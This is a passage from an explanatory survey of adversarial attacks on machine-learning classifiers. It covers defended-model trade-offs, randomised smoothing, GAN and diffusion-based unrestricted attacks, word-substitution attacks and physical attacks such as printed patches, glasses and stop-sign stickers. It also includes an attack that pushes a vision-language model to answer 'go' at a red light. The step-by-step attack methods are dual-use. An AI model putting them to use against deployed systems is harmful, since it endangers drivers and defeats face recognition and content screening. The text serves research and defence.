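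A buyer who can choose any network gives up more accuracy by choosing a defended one. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in the comparison is right 99.5% of the time, and the best defended model is right 93.6% of the time. Switching to the defended model would therefore shorten the average test set attack from 200 attempts to about 16.

If the undefended model fails on every attacked image, as the ordinary network in the 2020 table did, then by Goodfellow's comparison of benefits and drawbacks, the defence is worth using once attacks make up more than 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%, of all inputs. This applies only to attackers who stay within the limit on perturbation size.

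Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of accuracy. MixedNUTS, a combined model by Bai and colleagues, came within 4.27 points of the best undefended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, closer than any other defended model in that test.

### Whether scale would solve it

Larger models and more training data have raised robust accuracy, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss,

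L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. In their version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formula helped them match the previous best method with 20% less training computation. They then used more computation and 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 71%. Amini and colleagues have since reached 75.28%.

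The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best model took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the measured trend by a factor of nearly a billion, and the exact ceiling deserves little confidence. The slow growth is the more useful result, because it means that present methods cannot reach human-level robustness with any realistic amount of computation.

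Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that people would give the original label to only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack produces. In one case, people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse". If the estimate is right, up to 10 of the 26 points of error in the 74% result may come from images that no longer fit their labels, on which the model was not clearly wrong.

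Earlier studies found that attacks on ordinary networks fool people only when they have little time to look, whereas attacks on robust networks can fool people who look for longer. This is probably because a robust network relies more on the patterns that people use, so an attacker has to alter those patterns to fool it. If so, the norm ball would become a worse test as defences improve. To score well above 90%, a model would have to keep labels that people would change, as the certified digit model did.

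### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a proof of robustness instead of a measurement of robust accuracy. Cohen and colleagues proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed model returns the most frequent label.

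Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common label, A, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up, B. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The smoothed model's answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The proof works because a perturbation only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the attacker moves it a distance r, most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one, which limits how much the probabilities can change. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the copies labelled A from the rest. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), while the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal when r = R, so at any smaller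 distance A is still the most probable label.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, and R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.64 can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses and however much they know about the model.

This is a small region. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, so changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74. To cover every L∞ perturbation of 8/255 with the same two probabilities, the defender would need a σ of about 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The classifier would rarely get 90% of such noisy copies right. More noise increases R only while the classifier can still recognise the picture.

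The defender also has to estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, not with certainty. If 1,000 noisy copies all get label A, then pA is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. Since pB is at most 1 − pA, the provable radius is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the largest provable radius rises only to about 3.8σ, and the defender has to run the classifier 100,000 times for one image.

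A robustness proof covers only whether the model's answer can change within the perturbation limit. It does not show that the original answer was right, or that the correct label is the same for every input within the limit.

### Robustness to one norm and attacks in another

A model can resist perturbations in one norm and fail in another. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack with three perturbation budgets against CIFAR-10 models, regardless of which norm each model was trained for. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each model still classified correctly.

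| Model | Trained against | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | L∞ | 67.8 | 71.1 | 11.3 |
| Rade, first version | L∞ | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| Rade, second version | L2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| Jiang | L1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| Zhong | L0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L∞ | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |

Wang's model does well against L2 attacks, which its training did not include, but loses most of its accuracy under L1 attacks. This is probably because the budgets differ in how far they let an attacker change individual values. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, moves each by about 2.3/255, well inside the L∞ budget. An L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn four black pixels white. The total change is then only an eighth of what the L∞ budget permits, but it is concentrated in twelve values, and each moves 32 times as far as L∞ training allowed.

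ImageNet models show similar gaps. One model withstood L∞ attacks of size 4/255 on 53.9% of images, but L2 attacks of size 3.0 on only 20.3%. Scionis and colleagues' own combination of attacks lowered the L2 figure to 15.5%.

### Attacks that ignore the budget

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether an MNIST network would resist an attacker who has no limit on perturbation size and only has to keep the digit readable. Mądry and colleagues had trained the network for an L∞ budget of 0.3, and no one had broken it within that budget despite many attempts.

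Their first attack changes only the background. They defined the foreground as every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and the attacker may change the remaining pixels in any way. A person can still read the digit because the strokes and a margin around them are intact. The attack reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0%, although the network had classified 89.3% of digits correctly under Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack.

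The second attack draws a line across the image in a random direction, and tries another if the network's output is still correct. It took a median of 6 queries to find an error. The attacker did not need gradients, scores, or any knowledge of the network's design or training data.

Training with a larger ε would not help here. The background changes are so large in every norm that a ball of the same size around a clean digit would also contain other digits, and a model that kept one label throughout the ball would be useless as a classifier. The experiment shows that high accuracy inside the ball is weak evidence of accuracy under visible changes that leave the content alone. It used simple digits and a network trained for a single norm, so other robust models may not fail as completely.

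### Training on several kinds of perturbation

An obvious response is to train on more kinds of attack. Maini's model, trained on all three norms in the table, withstands L1 attacks on 41.3% of images, 30 points more than Wang's. But it scores about 32 points lower against L∞ attacks and 12 points lower against L2 attacks. Separate groups built the two models, so part of this gap may come from differences in their networks or training data, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding norms.

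Rade's two models allow a closer comparison because both use the ResNet-18 network design. The version trained on L2 scored 13.5 points lower than the other against L∞ attacks, but 11.4 points higher against L2 attacks and 37.8 points higher against L1 attacks. Its lowest score across the three norms is 43.1%, while Maini's lowest is 35.5%, so training on every norm is not always the best way to gain broad robustness. These scores do not show which model is safer against an attacker who can choose the norm for each image. Different norms may succeed on different images, so accuracy against all three together may be lower than any single score.

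Defenders can also train on changes that norms do not describe. Tramèr and colleagues argue that data augmentation, training on altered copies of inputs that keep their original meaning, may reduce both oversensitivity and the opposite problem of ignoring real changes. Training on random lines in the same way would probably stop Gilmer and colleagues' second attack, but the attacker could then draw something else.

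Defending against a particular method of attack can still be worthwhile when real attackers favour it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who saw that spammers were deliberately misspelling the words that filters looked for, and designed a filter that could handle the misspellings. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it stopped an attack that was common at the time.

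## Changing an image or text without a size limit

An attacker without a norm budget still tries to maximise the model's error, but the changed input must keep its original meaning. No formula can determine whether a picture still shows a dog, so attackers search a set of images that probably keep the meaning, and people check the results. The set can come from a few transformation parameters, from the latent code of a generative model, or from the steps of a diffusion model.

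### Searching over transformation parameters

A transformation T turns a photograph x into T(x, θ), where θ is a short list of numbers, such as a rotation angle and two shifts. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(T(x, θ)), y) over all θ in a permitted range.

The range of allowed transformations limits the attack, as ε does, and someone has to choose it to suit the task. Rotating a photo of a dog by ten degrees doesn't change the correct label, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

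The attacker has so few numbers to choose that they can try every combination. Thirty-one angles and five shifts in each of two directions give 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 pictures, which Google's image service would have accepted in about 26 seconds at its 2019 rate limit. The attacker needs only the label returned for each picture.

An early study of this kind, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), found that ordinary image classifiers were vulnerable to rotations and shifts, and that training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures gave relatively little protection. Gradient methods, which work well inside a norm ball, did not reliably find the worst rotation.

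Colour attacks work similarly. SemanticAdv, a 2018 attack that Fazlija and colleagues later tested on people, shifts each pixel's hue and saturation but not its brightness, which preserves shapes and shading. Some colour changes still alter the class, for example by making a lemon look like a lime. Natural Color Fool (NCF) tries to avoid implausible colours by dividing the picture into regions and recolouring each based on the colours found in a collection of real scenes.

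A smooth warp has many more parameters, because every pixel gets its own small displacement. The attacker again follows the gradient, and adds a penalty when neighbouring pixels move in different directions to keep outlines from breaking up.

### Searching the latent code of a generative model

A generative model G turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture. Some models also take a class y, such as "dog", so that G(z, y) is a new picture of a dog. If G were perfect, every code would give a recognizable picture of a dog, and the attacker would only have to find a code whose picture the classifier gets wrong.

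Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that has learned to make pictures by trying to fool a second network. Their attack has four parts:

1. **Start.** Choose the class y and draw a random code z⁰.
2. **Objective.** Look for a code z near z⁰ whose picture the attacked classifier f mislabels, while a second classifier C still gives it the label y.
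3. **Update.** Change z to reduce the objective. The pixels change only through the generator.
4. **Check.** Show the finished pictures to people.

*AT-GAN* (2019), a later paper on a related attack, writes the objective as

minimise λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log C(y | G(z, y)) − max over t ≠ y of log f(t | G(z, y)).

The first term penalizes moving any value in the code more than ε from its starting value. Because ε limits only the code, the picture may differ from the first one in every pixel. The second term rewards C's confidence in the intended class, and the third rewards f's confidence in a wrong one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms.

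Step 4 is necessary because C can be wrong too. *AT-GAN* points out that a picture C labels correctly may not look realistic to a person. The search looks for pictures on which C and f disagree, and f may be right about some of them. For example, if a generated picture looks like a cat, and C labels it "dog" while f labels it "cat", C is wrong.

Song and colleagues also tried adding a small trainable noise pattern to the generated image. With a suitable choice of generator, this version becomes an ordinary norm-bounded perturbation attack.

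Defenders can also train on generated pictures. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that this quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, because their generator stays fixed and the classifier can learn to classify all its outputs correctly. The paper's own attack keeps training the generator against the classifier, and the same defence failed to stop it. This attack succeeded about 80% of the time, which the paper calls roughly comparable to Song and colleagues' success rate.

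The latent code also helps an attacker who cannot see inside the model, because it has fewer values to search than the picture does. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, moved HopSkipJump's search from the pixels to the latent code of StyleGAN2, a generator known for realistic faces. If the code has 512 values, a step along a gradient estimated from 100 random directions achieves roughly 40% of the best possible increase in loss, compared with 2.6% for the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 picture.

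### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. An attacker can therefore intervene at each step.

To alter a particular photograph, an attacker can first run the denoising process backwards to find the photograph's latent code. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes this deterministic procedure, called DDIM inversion. The attacker then changes the code and has the model remove the noise again. Two widely used attacks, DiffAttack and ACA, use the classifier's gradient to change the code.

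Other attackers start from noise and have no original. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, developed one of the strongest attacks of this kind. It began with the observation that photographs which fool classifiers often contain something associated with the wrong class. A model that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand. Their attack draws such features in on purpose:

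1. Choose the true class y, a wrong class t and a random noise pattern. For an untargeted attack, t is the class whose name is closest in meaning to y, as measured by CLIP.
2. Ask the diffusion model to estimate the noise three times, with no prompt (ε₀), with a prompt naming y (ε_y), and with a prompt naming both classes (ε_both).
3. Combine the estimates as ε₀ + (1 − μ)ω(ε_y − ε₀) + μρ(ε_both − ε₀). The weights ω and ρ set how closely the picture follows each prompt, and μ, which starts at 0.2, sets how far it leans towards the mixture.
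4. Estimate what the finished picture will look like, apply several transformations to it, and average the classifier's scores over the results. Shift the noise estimate in the direction that raises the probability of t.
5. Remove a little noise and go back to step 2. At some steps, add noise again and repeat, so that the model can repair damage to the picture.
6. Run the classifier on the finished picture. If its answer is not t, increase μ and the weight on the classifier's gradient, and start again.

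The earliest steps don't use the classifier's gradient. Without the transformations in step 4, the gradient tends to add a faint pattern that only this classifier responds to, which would make the attack an ordinary perturbation. Rotating or cropping the picture disrupts such a pattern, so the attack has to add visible features of t.

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures per experiment, taking about 103 seconds for each, and compared the attack with others on nine ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the share of pictures misclassified when the attacker used ResNet-50's gradients, with the average for the other eight classifiers.

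| Attack | Starts from | ResNet-50 | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Photograph | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| PGD | Photograph | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| AutoAttack | Photograph | 100% | 8.2% |
| NCF | Photograph | 74.8% | 30.0% |
| DiffAttack | Photograph | 92.5% | 41.6% |
| ACA | Photograph | 78.8% | 49.6% |
| Classifier guidance alone, untargeted | Noise | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | Noise | 99.3% | 64.3% |

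The high transfer rates probably overstate the attack's success. Step 6 checks only that the classifier outputs t, and no step checks that a person would still label the image y. One of the published pictures has "burger" as its true class and "banana" as its target. If the diffusion model draws both, the classifier is not wrong to output "banana". The 5.7% baseline also comes from photographs, so it does not measure how often these classifiers mislabel pictures from the same generator when there is no attack. That rate may be high. Targeted classifier guidance, a simpler attack, had a success rate of 26% to 40% on every classifier it had not used, whichever model supplied the gradients.

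*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps the generated picture closer to a real one. It guides the diffusion model towards the wrong class and inserts visual information from a reference image, using a map of its salient regions.

### Keeping one particular object

Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the new picture show one particular object, such as the corgi mentioned earlier. They treat the attack as drawing pictures at random from a distribution,

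p_adv(x) ∝ p_dis(x) · exp(−c · L(f(x), t)).

The factor p_dis is high for pictures that resemble the object, and the other factor is high for pictures that the classifier labels t. If p_dis(x) is proportional to exp(−D(x, x₀)) for a photograph x₀, the logarithm of the product is −D(x, x₀) − c · L(f(x), t) plus a constant. Maximising the product is then the same as minimising Szegedy and colleagues' sum of a distance and a weighted loss. Zhang and colleagues replace that distance with a diffusion model trained on 30 pictures of the object, so a picture counts as close if it is likely to be a picture of this corgi.

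The experiment used 26 objects and 30 target classes, which gave 780 attacks on ResNet-50. Each attack generated ten pictures and kept one. The conservative rule keeps the successful picture for which the classifier's confidence in the target class is lowest, and the aggressive rule keeps the one for which it is highest. Five people then judged whether each picture showed the same item as the original.

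| Attack | Classifier gave the chosen wrong label | People saw the same item |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.2% | 18.6% |
| ACA | 6.0% | 28.1% |
| ProbAttack (trained on one picture) | 59.2% | 80.4% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, conservative | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, aggressive | 97.8% | 88.1% |

The judges had to answer "no" if a colour difference affected how recognisable the item was, which puts recolouring attacks such as NCF at a disadvantage. They also had to judge whether the item was the same, which is a stricter test than whether its class was the same. Even so, most of ACA's pictures no longer showed the same object, although ACA did well in Collins and colleagues' transfer test.

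The attack transferred poorly to other classifiers, which gave the chosen label at most 2.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their condition that the object keep its identity, because the attacks that transfer best add strong features of the target class and so lose that identity. Training the attack takes about eight hours per object on an H100 processor, after which each picture takes 75 seconds.

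### Asking people

When the size of a change is not limited, a tester cannot assume the original label still applies, so people have to judge whether the image still belongs to its original class and whether it looks ordinary. Many papers skip this step or use automated quality scores instead.

Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to standardise the second judgement. Their definition keeps the two conditions described earlier, that an altered picture keep its label and look about as real as unaltered ones, and adds three more. The original must have a single correct label, which rules out pictures like the burger with a banana. The model must label the original correctly, which rules out the test set attack. The change must come from a transformation that is not defined by a norm budget on the pixels. The definition also leaves out attacks that generate pictures from nothing, since these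 have no original.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), plus six attention checks. The 346 people who passed gave 34,600 ratings. They did not name the objects, so the ratings measure only how real the pictures look.

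Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether two sets of pictures look equally real, because a small study that finds no significant difference might have missed a real one. The test assumes that the average ratings differ by more than a chosen tolerance, and an attack passes only if the data reject that assumption. They set the tolerance at 0.2, based on how much the ratings of real photographs varied in simulated groups of participants.

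The attacks had full access to a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ perturbations of 4/255. ProbAttack appears in the study under the name AdvPP.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered pictures | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (recolours regions) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
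| ProbAttack | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. People most easily spotted the pictures from the attack that fooled the model most often. The most real-looking pictures came from the attack that fooled it least often. Altered pictures from SemanticAdv, one of the simplest attacks, got a better average rating than those from four of the other five.

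The study probably made the attacks seem easier to notice than they would be in use. Participants were searching for edits, had just practised finding them, and saw altered pictures half the time, whereas a moderator skimming ordinary uploads would be less suspicious. The robust model may also have forced larger changes than an ordinary one would.

Cheaper substitutes for human raters worked badly. A combined ranking from eight automated measures put NCF first, although people rated it last. When GPT-4o rated the same pictures, it detected 89% to 95% of those from four attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from ProbAttack. A full human study of one attack costs about £215, so researchers have little reason to avoid using human raters.

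### Two contests

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 has judges decide whether a changed picture still shows its original class, and discards any picture on which they disagree. One confident mistake defeats a defence, so an attack's average success rate matters very little. ProbAttack succeeded on 8.1% of pictures in the SCOOTER study, or 241 of 2,966. One such picture would be enough to defeat an equally weak defence in the contest, provided that the judges agreed on it and the model did not abstain.

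A 2021 ImageNet competition also had "unrestricted" in its name, but according to Fazlija and colleagues, its winning entry limits the perturbation, with a separate norm budget for each picture. They ran a related version without a pixel budget. They generated the pictures using other models and submitted them to the robust ResNet-50, and only 108 of 2,966 fooled it. People rated those 108 at −0.52 on average, about the same as ProbAttack's pictures, and the attack also failed the equivalence test.

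### Replacing words

Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a text, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a film review, so limiting the number of changed words does not ensure that the correct label stays the same. Attackers instead test whether the changed text keeps its original meaning and reads fluently.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues showed how in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), where they attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker sees the classifier's scores but not its gradients, and changes a review as follows:

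1. Pick a word and list its nearest neighbours in a numerical map of word meanings. Ordinary maps put "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences, so the attacker uses one adjusted to keep synonyms near each other and opposites apart.
2. Remove the candidates that a language model finds unlikely next to the surrounding words.
3. Keep the replacement that most raises the score of the wrong label.
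4. Do this for a whole group of altered reviews, combine the most successful ones, and repeat until the label changes.

The attack also caps the share of words it may change, so it still has a size limit in addition to the two tests. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews. Twenty people then read successful examples and gave 92.3% of them the original label. If those examples were typical, the attack caused a real error on about 90% of the reviews, and in the other successes it may have changed the review's meaning.

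A spam message has to convey its advertisement, but readers will tolerate clumsy grammar, so the spammer can skip step 2 and use misspellings and odd word choices that a fluent review could not contain.

### Whether dropping the limit helps the attacker

An attacker who has the gradients of an undefended model gains almost nothing by using a diffusion model. In Collins and colleagues' test, PGD and AutoAttack fooled ResNet-50 at least 99.4% of the time, and they need much less computation than a diffusion model.

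Attacks without a size limit do better when the attacker cannot see the model or the defender has prepared for small perturbations. NatADiff's pictures fooled two adversarially trained classifiers about 65% and 67% of the time, while PGD's rates were 4.9% and 8.1%, close to the error on clean photographs. The gap is smaller than it looks, for the reasons given above. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) tested attacks on twelve defences, half of them input filters, and calls such defences ineffective against attacks without a size limit. One of the attacks, SAE, raised the average error from 6.9% to 31.1%, which is a serious failure for the defences, although most of the attack's attempts still failed.

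Training on small perturbations seems to help against some large ones. DiffAttack's success rate was 92.5% on the ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Collins and colleagues and 45.2% on the robust one tested by Fazlija and colleagues. ACA's rate was also lower on the robust model (42.8%, compared with 78.8%), but NCF's was higher (92.2%, compared with 74.8%). The two studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough.

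The larger action space helps an attacker under a stealth constraint less than it appears to, because people noticed every kind of change that Fazlija and colleagues tested. A payload constraint is easier to meet. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone selling a banned weapon on a site that screens photographs. Buyers need to recognise the exact model but do not care about the background, so the seller, unlike the pirate streaming the boxing match, can generate new pictures of it until one passes.

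Needing human judges is mainly a problem for researchers, who have to estimate how often an attack works. But the seller needs only one picture that works, and can look at it before uploading it.

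## Attacks on physical objects and working software

An attacker can only fool a camera by changing an object in front of it, and can only fool a malware detector with a program that runs. A norm budget does not describe either constraint.

### Between the object and the model

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to attacking a road-sign classifier. The attacker can put something on the sign but cannot control the background, which changes as the car approaches. The pattern has to work at many distances and angles, in changing light and weather, and perhaps through a dirty lens. A camera may fail to record very small changes to the sign. A printer can produce only some colours, and it reproduces those slightly inaccurately.

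Printing can introduce errors much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network in every attempt when they could edit all the pixels of a face, changing them by an average of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they printed and scanned perturbations, the average error was 22.9, about 13 times as large.

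Other researchers had fooled a classifier with printed images and a phone camera, but they photographed the pages roughly head-on. Small changes in viewpoint often removed the effect.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the camera part of the search. Let r be one way in which the world might change the attacker's design x′ before it reaches the model, such as a rotation, a shadow or camera noise, and let R be the range of such changes that the attacker expects. For an original design x and a wrong label t, expectation over transformation (EOT) tries to

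maximise over x′ the average over r in R of [ log P(t | r(x′)) − λ · d(r(x′), r(x)) ].

P is the probability that the model gives to t, d measures how different two pictures look, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The distance compares the two designs as the camera would record them, because a viewer sees the object under the same conditions. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the range of angles, distances, light levels and printing errors to prepare for.
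2. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply each one to the current design.
3. Run the model on the results, and trace the gradient back through each transformation to the design.
4. Average the gradients, take a step, and clip the design to valid colours.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new transformations, then make the object.

For a solid object, the design x is the colour pattern on its surface, and the transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint is fixed, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of colours in the pattern plus a constant. The whole image is therefore Mx + b, and its gradient is easy to compute.

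Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball designed so that Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, would label the turtle "rifle" and the baseball "espresso". They photographed each object 100 times from different viewpoints.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Ordinary prints of the same objects got the correct label every time. The attackers had full access to the classifier. They report that a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger perturbation, so a pattern meant to work from every viewpoint has to be more visible. EOT maximises an average, so the finished object can still fail from some viewpoints.

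### Patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. Their attacker covers part of the scene with a patch p, which may have any colours. If A(p, x, l, r) is the picture x with the patch transformed by r and placed at l, the attacker tries to

maximise over p the average over x, l and r of log P(t | A(p, x, l, r)).

Because the average covers many pictures, the attacker does not need to know what else will be in the scene. VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, the patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier has to pick one label for a picture with several objects, and that a patch with stronger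 toaster-like features than any real toaster can therefore outweigh everything else in the picture.

The patch is reliable because it is large. An attacker who knows the model and wants any wrong answer for one small picture may need to change only a single pixel, but a patch that has to produce a chosen label in any scene takes up far more of the picture. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the image. An attacker can disguise a patch by keeping it close to a starting design, such as a tie-dye pattern, and it still keeps much of its effect. Brown and colleagues add that people who notice a patch may take it for art, although they did not test this.

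In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* compared two attacks on PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model. One perturbed the whole image and the other changed only a patch of it. The model received a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The attacker had full access to the model and used PGD to raise the score of "go" relative to "stop".

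| PGD steps | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

The final gap makes "go" about 3,400 times as likely as "stop". The attacker could also make the model output "eject", a word the designer of a driving system might never have planned for.

NVIDIA then optimised only a white square in the picture, to imitate a sticker. The resulting patches needed pixel-perfect placement, and NVIDIA considers them unlikely to work as real stickers unless the attacker also uses EOT. This sensitivity to placement matters less when a program reads a screenshot, because an advertiser's banner can appear in it without camera noise or a change of angle.

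### Glasses and stop signs

Sharif and colleagues confined their physical attack to the front of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the pixels in a face picture. They collected a set X of photographs of the wearer and looked for one pattern δ that worked on all of them. To impersonate a person t, the wearer has to

minimise over δ the sum over x in X of L(f(x + δ), t) + κ₁ · TV(δ) + κ₂ · NPS(δ).

TV is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and cameras record such differences badly. The non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together a colour's distances from all the printable colours, so it is zero for any colour the printer can produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. Printing a frame cost about $0.22.

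Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. "Dodging" means the network identified the wearer as someone else. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence passed a threshold.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
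| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success of impersonation depended heavily on the target, whom the researchers picked at random, so an intruder who must impersonate a particular employee might fail. Wearer C needed larger frames against the smaller network, probably because he was the only person in its training data who wore glasses. The wearers knew both networks completely. They stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression, in a room without exterior windows. Sharif and colleagues consider these conditions realistic for a door inside a building, but a street camera would be much harder to fool.

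Eykholt and colleagues tested an attack outdoors by putting stickers designed to look like graffiti on a stop sign. Their search for a perturbation combined real photographs of signs with simulated changes, and a mask restricted the perturbation to chosen areas. To place the mask, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, then put the stickers where the changes were concentrated. They tested two classifiers, one trained mainly on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier reported the chosen speed-limit sign.

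| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling words | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The car approached the sign in a straight line at up to 20 miles an hour. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves and gave the attack full access to them. They also cropped each image by hand, so the classifier received a neat picture of the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the targeted success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. This experiment did not include one, although the group reports attacking a detector in later work.

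### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, the system a car uses to read traffic signs. For several years there were few tests of this kind, and each used a single car model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', to try to hide traffic signs from four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two substitute models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times.

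Only two of the 30 combinations worked, though both worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, but neither hid a speed limit sign from it. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

The original researchers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks. Their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used to design them, so poor copying is an unlikely explanation. All the tests took place on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles an hour.

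Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is one reason for the failures. They showed a sign to each car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, but a fake sign has to be detected only once.

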